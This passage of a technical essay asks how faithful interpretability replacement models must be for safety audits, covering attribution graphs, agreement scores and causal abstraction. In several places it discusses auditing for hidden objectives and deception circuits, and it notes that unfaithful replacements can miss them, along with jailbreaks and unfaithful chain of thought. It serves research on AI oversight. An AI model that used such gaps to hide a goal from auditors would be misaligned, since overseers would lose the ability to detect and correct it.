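# How faithful a replacement model must be for safety auditing and deception detection

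## Replacement models and the audits that use them

A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which researchers have swapped the parts that are hardest to interpret for more interpretable ones, trained to imitate the originals. In circuit tracing, researchers run this copy on a piece of text and follow how information moves through it from input to output. Circuit tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation, rather than only its inputs and outputs as ordinary testing does.

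Much of the interest in replacement models comes from AI safety. A language model can pass every behavioural test and still have learned a goal or habit that its developers would not want. An auditor who could read the model's computation could rely less on those tests. But circuit tracing shows the computation of the replacement model, so a circuit found there is evidence about the original network only to the extent that the two match. Researchers disagree about how closely they must match, and in what respects.

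The method took its current form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They tried it on a small 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What the original network computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to the vectors it received. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

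$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling step that keeps the vectors at a steady size. Every step is an addition, so the stream at any depth is the original token vectors plus everything earlier layers have added. This makes tracing much easier, because it makes sense to ask how much of a vector at layer 12 came from layer 3.

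Attention moves information between token positions. It computes a weight for each pair of positions, and these weights (the attention pattern) determine how much of one position's information reaches the other. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Much of a network's factual recall seems to happen in the MLPs.

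Replacement models are necessary because neurons don't each stand for one concept, so an auditor learns very little from seeing one neuron activate. Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many others respond strongly to several unrelated ones, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron serves many concepts.

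### From transcoder to replacement model

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored a way round the neurons. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input while nearly all of its own units stay silent. For an MLP with input $x$ and output $y$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$$

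and training minimizes $\|y-\hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Because so few features are active on any given input, each one often corresponds to a concept that people can name. The squared error rewards close imitation and the $\lambda$ term penalizes activity, and the two pull against each other. Some reconstruction error is therefore the price of readability, and researchers set that price when they choose $\lambda$.

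An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also breaks a vector into features. But it reconstructs its input, so it describes a state of the network and doesn't explain the step that produced that state. A transcoder replaces that step. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

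A transcoder of this kind, a per-layer transcoder or PLT, writes only to the output of its own layer. Networks often strengthen the same concept over several layers in a row, and a trace through PLTs fills up with near-duplicates. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to cure this. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, with $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

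$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output $y^\ell$ by adding up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

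$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $c$ is a constant, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates the vectors that feature $i$ writes to all its output layers. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off near one, so for strongly active features the penalty is close to a simple count. It therefore favours a single CLT feature that writes to ten layers, which adds one tanh term, over ten PLT features that do the same job, which add ten.

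Using a CLT instead of a PLT shortens the graphs, but it also changes what they show. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The PLT trace contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT trace is much easier to read, but it leaves out something the PLT trace showed, which is that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original network works that way, the CLT trace misrepresents it.

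CLTs are large. The biggest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the network's depth. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, would take roughly 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip. Outside groups can now train smaller ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on a machine with eight H100s. Most auditors outside the large laboratories will work at about that scale.

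To build the replacement model, researchers replace the output of every MLP in the original network with the CLT's reconstruction and leave the attention layers unchanged. The CLT learned from the original network's activations, but each layer now receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already distorted, so errors build up with depth. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest CLT agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about half the time.

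To match the original network more closely on a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors, and the error $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ that the CLT makes at every layer and position. Then they hold the patterns and factors fixed and add the errors back as constants. The resulting model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original network on that prompt.

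This exactness doesn't show that the CLT is good, because a CLT that output only zeros would pass the same test, with the error terms containing the whole of every MLP output. A better CLT has features that reconstruct more of the MLP outputs, leaving less for the error terms to supply. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

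### Attribution graphs

With attention and normalization frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity in the local replacement model is each feature's threshold. The steps between features are just multiplication and addition, so researchers can draw the computation as a graph with exact numbers on its edges.

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the active features at each position, for the likeliest next tokens, and for the reconstruction errors. The edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the weight

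$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. The input to a feature, before its threshold applies, is then the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

Error nodes, unlike most other nodes, have no interpretation. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

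Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features into "supernodes" and label them, mostly by hand. The diagram of a few boxes and arrows that appears in a paper is the result of all these steps, several of which involve human judgement.

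Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it can show that information travelled from one position to another but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention went there because the word before it was also "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report that this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

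### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known small graph comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the network answers "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A network might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text, and the output would be the same in both cases.

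In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas. The Texas features and a group of features for capitals together feed into features that promote the word "Austin". To illustrate the sum rule with invented numbers, suppose an Austin-promoting feature has a threshold of 2 and receives +3 from the Texas features, +2 from the capital features, −0.5 from all other features together and +0.3 from error nodes. Its input is 4.8, so it is active. Without the Texas features, its input would be 1.8 and it would be inactive.

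So far, this prediction concerns only the local replacement model. To test it in the original network, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features while the network processed the prompt and switched on California features in their place. The network then output "Sacramento".

This is good evidence, and the graph alone could not have supplied it. If Haiku had relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state in the middle of the computation should not have produced the new state's capital, because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The experiment supports a fairly specific claim, that the network represents the state and uses that representation to find the capital. It does not test the finer detail of the graph. Experiments of this type usually change whole groups of features at once and hold the attention patterns fixed, and Ameisen and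 colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Anyone with an open model can now run such tests with *circuit-tracer*, a free software package that computes attribution graphs and sets features to chosen values.

### What auditors want to know

The method's usefulness for safety depends on whether auditors can use it to answer harder questions of the same form as the example about Dallas being in Texas. Three such questions come up often.

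Auditors may check whether a model pursues a hidden objective. Training can instil a goal that a model does not mention when asked and that shows up in its behaviour only on certain inputs. Researchers practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In a real audit, the auditor does not know what the goal would be or whether there is one. If the auditor finds nothing, a developer may want to rely on that result. Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a deception circuit in the replacement model does not imply its absence in the original network.

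Auditors can use a replacement model to trace the cause of a refusal. The refusal may come from features that represent the harm in a request, or from something shallower, such as an alarming word. The difference affects how the model responds when someone rephrases the request. Auditors can also trace how a model responds to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to comply when it should have declined.

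Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people who monitor them would like to trust it. The written steps may be the ones that led to the answer, or they may be a plausible explanation for an answer the network reached in some other way.

The *Biology* paper has a case study for each of these. In all three, the auditor wants to know what inside the original network caused its behavior, so the kind of match between the replacement model and the original matters.

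### Three levels of match

Output agreement means that the replacement model predicts the same tokens as the original network, or nearly the same probabilities. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a circuit study of models of several sizes, uses the two common measures. Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves:

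$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,p_{\text{repl}}) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{orig}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(v)}{p_{\text{repl}}(v)}$$

with the sum running over candidate tokens $v$. The measures can disagree. If the original network splits two tokens 51 to 49 and the replacement model splits them 49 to 51, top-1 agreement records a miss while the KL divergence is almost zero. If the original gives its favourite token 95% and the replacement gives it 35% but still ranks it first, top-1 agreement records a hit.

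Activation agreement means that the replacement model reproduces the original network's internal activations, layer by layer. The usual score is the squared reconstruction error on ordinary text, divided by the natural variation of the activations so that layers of different scale are comparable. It is an average, and an average can hide bad cases. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a worst-case criterion instead. For a transcoder TC at layer $k$ they require

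$$\|\text{MLP}_k(\tilde{H}) - \text{TC}_k(\tilde{H})\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \tilde{H} \in \mathcal{H}_k$$

where $\mathcal{H}_k$ contains the activations that small changes to a sentence could cause, such as the exchange of a word for a synonym. In words, no single coordinate of the output may be off by more than $\delta$ on any of them.

Small errors in each layer's substitute can accumulate when all the substitutes run together, so good activation agreement at each layer does not guarantee output agreement. Careful studies measure both. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, scores each of its 32 transcoders against the MLP it replaces, then swaps in all 32 at once and compares the finished images.

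Mechanistic faithfulness means that the replacement model reaches its results by the same causal steps as the original. Researchers usually test it with interventions, in which they make the same change to an internal state in both models and compare the downstream effects. If the effects are similar in direction and size, the two models plausibly share a mechanism, at least around that point. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects matched fairly well one layer after the change but much less well many layers later.

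A replacement model could match every activation and still work differently. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a single Dallas feature at an early layer could write the pattern for Texas into the middle layers and the pattern for Austin into the late ones, because a CLT feature can write to many layers. Every layer's activations and the output would then match the original network's, but nothing in the replacement model would read the Texas pattern to produce the answer. If the Texas pattern were swapped for the California one, the replacement model would still answer "Austin", whereas the original network switches to "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a CLT with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function, and would then go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

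*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes similar levels for a related problem, explaining a closed commercial model by studying an open one. It distinguishes three kinds of agreement between the models: in their outputs, in how their outputs change when parts of the input are removed, and in how their internals respond.

Opinions differ on how much faithfulness an audit needs. Some hold that output and activation agreement are enough, because a replacement model that tracks the original at every layer, over a broad range of text, is unlikely to use a different mechanism. Others require mechanistic faithfulness before anyone makes a safety claim, because a claim about a hidden objective or a deceptive step is a claim about causes, and a replacement model like the one that jumps from Dallas to Austin would get the causes wrong. Still others set no fixed standard. For them, the replacement model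 only has to match well enough to suggest hypotheses worth testing, and interventions on the original network then provide the evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses that still need validation. This approach suits a positive finding such as the Texas step, which an auditor can test by switching off a feature. If the graphs contain no sign of a hidden objective, the auditor has no feature to switch off, and it is less clear what experiment would confirm that there isn't one.

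## The view that matching outputs and activations is enough

Auditors can measure how well a replacement model matches the original network before they look at any circuits, and without a hypothesis about what might be hidden in the original. They can do this on thousands of ordinary prompts and get a number that other people can check. People who consider a close match sufficient treat a circuit in the replacement model as good evidence of the same circuit in the original, and the absence of a circuit as evidence that the original lacks it too.

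Few researchers defend this view outright. It usually appears as a step in a method, where researchers report an agreement score, judge it high enough, and go on to analyze the circuits.

### Agreement scores in two circuit studies

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* gives an example. It traces circuits in four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, as they handle a store of facts about a user. The models perform three operations, which are writing (extracting facts from a conversation), managing (deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact) and reading (answering a question from the store). The paper tests each circuit by comparing how much the probability of the model's top answer changes when the circuit's ten most important features are switched off and when ten random features from the same layers are switched off. In the smallest model, the difference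 was 0.259 for managing, but 0.004 for writing and 0.012 for reading, both too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers concluded that small models can route memories before they have detectable circuits for the content. To rule out the possibility that the smallest model had such circuits but its transcoders missed them, they ran 50 prompts per operation through the original and the replacement model at each size. For the smallest model, top-1 agreement was 98.7% and the average KL divergence, computed over the 100 highest-scoring tokens, was 0.0004. At the other sizes, top-1 agreement was at least 97.3% and the divergence stayed below 0.003. The researchers took the result for the smallest model as "ruling out decomposition quality" as an explanation.

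These scores show very close agreement. A 98.7% match on 150 prompts means that the two models disagreed on two of them. A KL divergence of 0.0004 is about what you would get if the original gave two tokens a probability of 50% each and the replacement gave them 51.4% and 48.6%. The prompts make agreement easier, since each one ends partway into a structured answer, and a managing prompt allows only four operations. Still, the test shows that the smallest replacement model doesn't simply fail at the task.

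A high top-1 score isn't enough to conclude that a circuit is missing. A replacement model could reach the right token through features so scattered that switching off any ten has little effect. Something similar happened in the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, where the effect for writing grew from 0.224 to 0.358 when the researchers switched off 100 features instead of ten. An auditor who finds no deception circuit may likewise have missed one that is spread across many features. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that their causal claims depend on how faithfully the transcoders decompose the MLPs.

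*DifFRACT* applies the same reasoning to its image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps. For the test with all 32 transcoders swapped in, the researchers used 512 prompts and no error terms. They compared the images as latents, the compressed arrays of numbers that a decoder later turns into pixels, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(l_{\text{orig}}, l_{\text{repl}}) = \frac{l_{\text{orig}}\cdot l_{\text{repl}}}{\|l_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|l_{\text{repl}}\|}$$

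A value of 1 means the two arrays point in the same direction. The average was 0.78, with a mean squared error of 0.48. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the similarity between images of two different subjects. The pictures are more informative. The replacement model kept the composition, object placement and style, and its errors were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The researchers judged the transcoders "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis", and also tested many of their circuits with interventions.

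Their judgement is reasonable for the questions they asked, which were mostly about which objects appear and what colour they are, but it would transfer badly to an audit for a hidden objective. This replacement model kept the composition but lost fine detail, and a behaviour that appears only on rare inputs is closer to the fine detail.

### How closely the largest CLTs match

Ameisen and colleagues found agreement of about 50% with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, far below the 98.7% in the memory study, partly because their test was harder. They sampled prompts from an open collection of text similar to training data, and kept only those on which the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removed easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, which even a badly distorted model would probably get right. The two figures therefore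 can't be compared directly, and agreement on unfiltered text would presumably be higher. The score rose as the CLTs grew, and CLTs scored higher than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

For activation agreement, *DifFRACT* writes the normalized reconstruction error as

$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}{\sum_j \text{Var}(y_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the MLP's output. Zero is a perfect match. A transcoder that ignored its input and always gave the average output would score 1. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Read in this way, about a fifth of the variation in Haiku's MLP outputs is missing from the reconstruction.

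The contents of the missing fifth are what matter for an audit. It may be mostly noise, but some of it consists of concepts the CLT has no feature for, because even 30 million features don't cover everything the model represents. If a concept is active on one token in a million, a CLT can miss it completely with little change in the average error. The error can also be far above average on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

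For this reason they also score individual attribution graphs. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Only tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so all influence on the output starts at one or the other. The replacement score is the share of this influence that starts at tokens. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error node, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

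Suppose every node in a graph receives 20% of its input from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.8 regardless of path length. The replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if every path from the tokens has two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ if every path has four, because each step adds more error.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example prompt, traced with a CLT and with PLTs of the same total size:

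| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT explains each step about as well as the PLTs do, but its replacement score is far higher, probably mainly because its paths are shorter. In graphs for another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. A rough calculation gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported scores, although it combines figures from two prompts. Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original network also takes few steps. Both scores measure how much of the graph runs through readable parts, so neither tests whether it does.

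A replacement model can pass an output test and still leave much of the original model's computation unreadable, as happened with the image generator. In *DifFRACT*'s pruned graphs for image features, other features supplied 46% of the target feature's input on average, and error nodes supplied 30%. For text features, other features supplied 84%.

### Matching the computation step by step

Olah (2025) gives the best argument that matching activations constrains the mechanism, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he describes as very preliminary. He compares the problem to sorting. Two programs that produce the same sorted lists may use different algorithms, but if their memory must also match after every computational step, he suggests that they probably use the same one.

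For example, bubble sort swaps neighbours that are out of order, so it takes the list 3, 2, 1 through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before it reaches 1, 2, 3. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, which sorts the same list in one swap. The outputs are identical, but comparing the lists after each swap shows that the programs differ.

Per-layer transcoders are under a similar constraint. Each one replaces a single MLP and has to predict its output using only one nonlinear operation, just as the MLP does. In training, each transcoder receives the original network's true activations as input, so a deviation at one layer can't start a different route through the rest of the network. This leaves much less room for a different mechanism than output agreement alone does. Both the memory study and the image study use transcoders of this kind, which makes their reliance on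 agreement more defensible.

The argument depends on testing many inputs. On the list 3, 1, 2, both sorting programs produce 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, so comparing them on that list alone would wrongly suggest that they are the same. Ameisen and colleagues therefore put their hope in matching every layer across a broad range of training text, but they add that this guarantees nothing. Olah doesn't think step-by-step matching settles the question even for an ordinary transcoder, and constructs one that matches closely by memorizing an example that the original network treats like any other.

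For a CLT the argument is even weaker, because its features can also write to later layers. The CLT for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers (the first layer has no MLP), so it has 17 sets of weights for writing to a feature's own layer and 136 for writing to later ones. In the sorting comparison, a program with this freedom could read the starting list once and write out all the intermediate lists in advance. Similarly, a single Dallas feature could write both the Texas and the Austin patterns. Replacing several steps with a direct jump from input to output is called depth collapse, and a perfect activation score doesn't rule it out.

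There are limits to what a CLT can collapse. A feature's input is a weighted sum, to which the feature applies one threshold, and some functions can't be computed that way. Ameisen and colleagues give addition as an example. Let $f(a,b)$ be the input to a feature when the model adds $a$ and $b$. If the feature reads the two numbers separately, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Take the threshold as zero. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1+4 and 2+3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is wrong. The CLT needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues did find features for particular pairs of digits that supply it.

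So a CLT can't skip the intermediate steps of every systematic calculation, but it can much more easily collapse a memorized association into one step. It isn't clear which of these a hidden objective would resemble. An auditor who chooses a replacement model by its agreement scores will tend to choose a CLT over PLTs, even though those scores are weaker evidence about mechanism for a CLT.

### Why an exact match on one prompt is no evidence

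The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original exactly, however poor the transcoders are, so the match doesn't show that the transcoders are good. *DifFRACT* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.78 without the error terms. With them, and with attention and normalization frozen, the similarity ranged from 0.985 when the researchers replaced the first of the four generation steps to 1.0000 when they replaced the last. The remaining difference was rounding error. The second test was easier in one respect, because it replaced one step at a time, but the transcoders' quality had no effect on the result. When the researchers compute attributions, they insert the stored MLP outputs directly and don't run the transcoders in the forward pass.

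Readers of an agreement score therefore need to know whether the replacement model included error terms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* does not make this clear. If the researchers had added the errors back and frozen attention, agreement should have been 100% apart from rounding, however good or bad the transcoders were. The reported figures of 97.3% and 98.7% suggest that they left the errors out, although rounding could also reverse a few near-ties.

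### What agreement can establish

Measuring agreement between the original model and its replacement without error terms can rule out a grossly bad replacement. If the two often disagree on the kind of prompt under audit, the replacement lacks something that the original uses there, and the auditor can look for the layers and positions with the largest errors. Agreement scores also help auditors choose between two transcoders of the same design.

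Matching activations also supports claims about what information a network holds at some point. Olah observes that the standard for describing a network's representations is lenient, since features that explain the activations and each stand for one thing are a valid account of what the activations contain. An auditor might use such features to find that a model represents a request as a test. But this wouldn't show whether that representation changed the answer, because a feature can match the activations well without taking part in the computation that the auditor attributes to it.

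*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recovering features, makes a similar distinction. It grades claims about features on six levels, separates being able to substitute a component from giving a causal explanation, and holds that claims near the top require an intervention. It also reports that sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The same may not be true of transcoders, but a score means little until someone has checked what a nearly untrained dictionary would get.

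Some circuits in a replacement model can be right even if its score is mediocre. The Texas step in the Dallas prompt held up in the original network, although the CLT used to find it misses about a fifth of the variation in the MLP outputs.

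## The view that a safety claim needs the same causal steps

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so one can accept it without trusting the CLT's scores. People who hold the strict view think a circuit in a replacement model is evidence about the original network only after a test of this kind, whatever the agreement score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares replacement models to the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of the species they want to understand. Biologists have to show that a finding in mice holds in that species before they can claim it does.

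The argument for the strict view has three premises:

1. Two networks with different mechanisms can agree on every input that anyone tests.
2. They may still give different results on inputs that nobody has tested.
3. Safety claims are mostly about inputs that nobody has tested, such as the situations a model will meet after release.

It follows that agreement on tested inputs can't support a safety claim on its own.

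The first premise isn't controversial. The third is why auditors have more reason to worry than most researchers do. By the time an auditor looks for a hidden objective, the original network has usually behaved well on the test prompts. A replacement model with the same outputs behaves well on them too, so the auditor learns nothing new from that.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is only a claim about what may happen. If two networks that agree closely on a wide range of text nearly always agree on other inputs too, the argument is valid but gives an auditor little reason to worry. How much it should worry an auditor therefore depends largely on how easily different mechanisms lead to different outputs in practice.

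Olah considers unfaithfulness a more important concern than another common complaint about transcoders, that they describe mechanisms clumsily, for instance by breaking one continuous quantity into many separate features. A clumsy description takes longer to understand, but an unfaithful one is wrong even if it is easy to read.

### Simplified models that failed on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for the second premise in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, though they did not use transcoders. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the models could close a bracket that had opened at least ten positions earlier. The second attention layer does this by attending to the most recent bracket that is still open.

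The researchers then simplified the vectors that this layer compares to compute attention by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most. With four directions kept, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on arrangements of brackets that appeared in training. On arrangements that were absent from training, the original still closed nearly every bracket correctly, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

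The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needs on harder inputs. This is a bad sign for audits because a feature can contribute very little to the variation on ordinary text and still determine the output on rare text.

A simplified model can also be misleading by doing better than the original. In one test, Friedman and colleagues changed the attention pattern so that the layer attended only to its highest-scoring position. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. An auditor who relied on the simplified model would have overestimated how dependably the original follows the rule.

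The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. When the task was to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the function, simplifying one attention head lowered agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other programming languages. But more deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap, so a simplified model doesn't always diverge from its original on unfamiliar inputs. These models were tiny, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suspected that simplifying a whole circuit at once could widen the gap.

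### Matched interventions

People who reject output agreement as a standard need to propose another one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the most fully developed proposal, a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model is a true simplification of a more detailed one.

The theory treats a neural network as a causal model, where each activation is a variable and a rule computes it from other variables. An intervention changes one or more of these rules. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives three examples: setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a linear formula, and copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

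Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the proposed explanation. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every permitted intervention } i$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, and Solve gives the resulting values of all its variables. The map $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the explanation, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the terms of the explanation. The condition requires each intervention on the network to have the same effect, after translation by $\tau$, as the corresponding intervention on the explanation.

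Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two pairs of shapes as input. It should output "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed explanation has three steps: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and compare the two results.

Suppose the input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". A researcher then runs the network on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match, and copies the activations that supposedly encode the first pair's result into the first run. According to the explanation, the network should now compute that neither pair matches and answer "true". If it still answers "false", the explanation is wrong about what those activations do.

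This operation is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the explanation give the same output. Ordinary output agreement is the special case in which both runs use the same input. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and therefore 81 such cases, but there are 6,561 ways to pair an input to run with an input to copy from. An explanation could match the network in all 81 same-input cases and still fail on many of the other swaps.

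Barez and colleagues suggest applying the same test to replacement models, with the replacement model's features as the explanation's variables. They would also like a theorem that limits how much two mechanisms can differ at a given reconstruction error. This would help people who consider close agreement sufficient, because they would know how large a difference in mechanism a good score rules out.

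No replacement model will match the original network under every intervention, so Geiger and colleagues define an approximate match. Researchers choose a similarity measure and a probability distribution over interventions, then summarize the results in one number, such as an average. As with reconstruction error, an average can hide failures on the few interventions that involve a hidden objective, so some researchers use the largest discrepancy instead.

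### A transcoder that memorized an example

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can fail this standard even though it replaces only one layer. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It does this with two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On varied random inputs, a transcoder learns these same two features for each number.

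Olah then repeated one input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the transcoder's training examples. The original network does not treat this input differently from others, but the transcoder developed a feature that activates on it and outputs the whole answer. The features that would normally handle the three numbers shifted so that they stayed inactive for this input.

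This happens because the penalty on activity favors memorizing, which needs only one active feature on the repeated input, while the original's method needs three. Olah found that the effect depended on the product of how often the input recurs and how strong the penalty is.

In an invented example, the memorizing feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and writes the result to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, the feature's value is 1 and all three outputs are correct. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.5, the original network returns 0.5, 1, 1, but the memorizing feature alone returns 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, because it makes each output depend on all three inputs, whereas in the original each output depends only on its own input. Olah found that penalizing this kind of mismatch during training largely removed the feature in his toy model.

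Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as legal notices and standard greetings, and language models memorize some of them. A memorizing feature in a transcoder may therefore be faithful. But an auditor who finds one can't tell from the trace whether the original network memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

### A CLT that skipped a step

A memorizing feature in a per-layer transcoder still does its work within one layer. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed that a CLT can remove a whole step. To know the true mechanism, they set the weights of a small network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ and each input is 1 or −1. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

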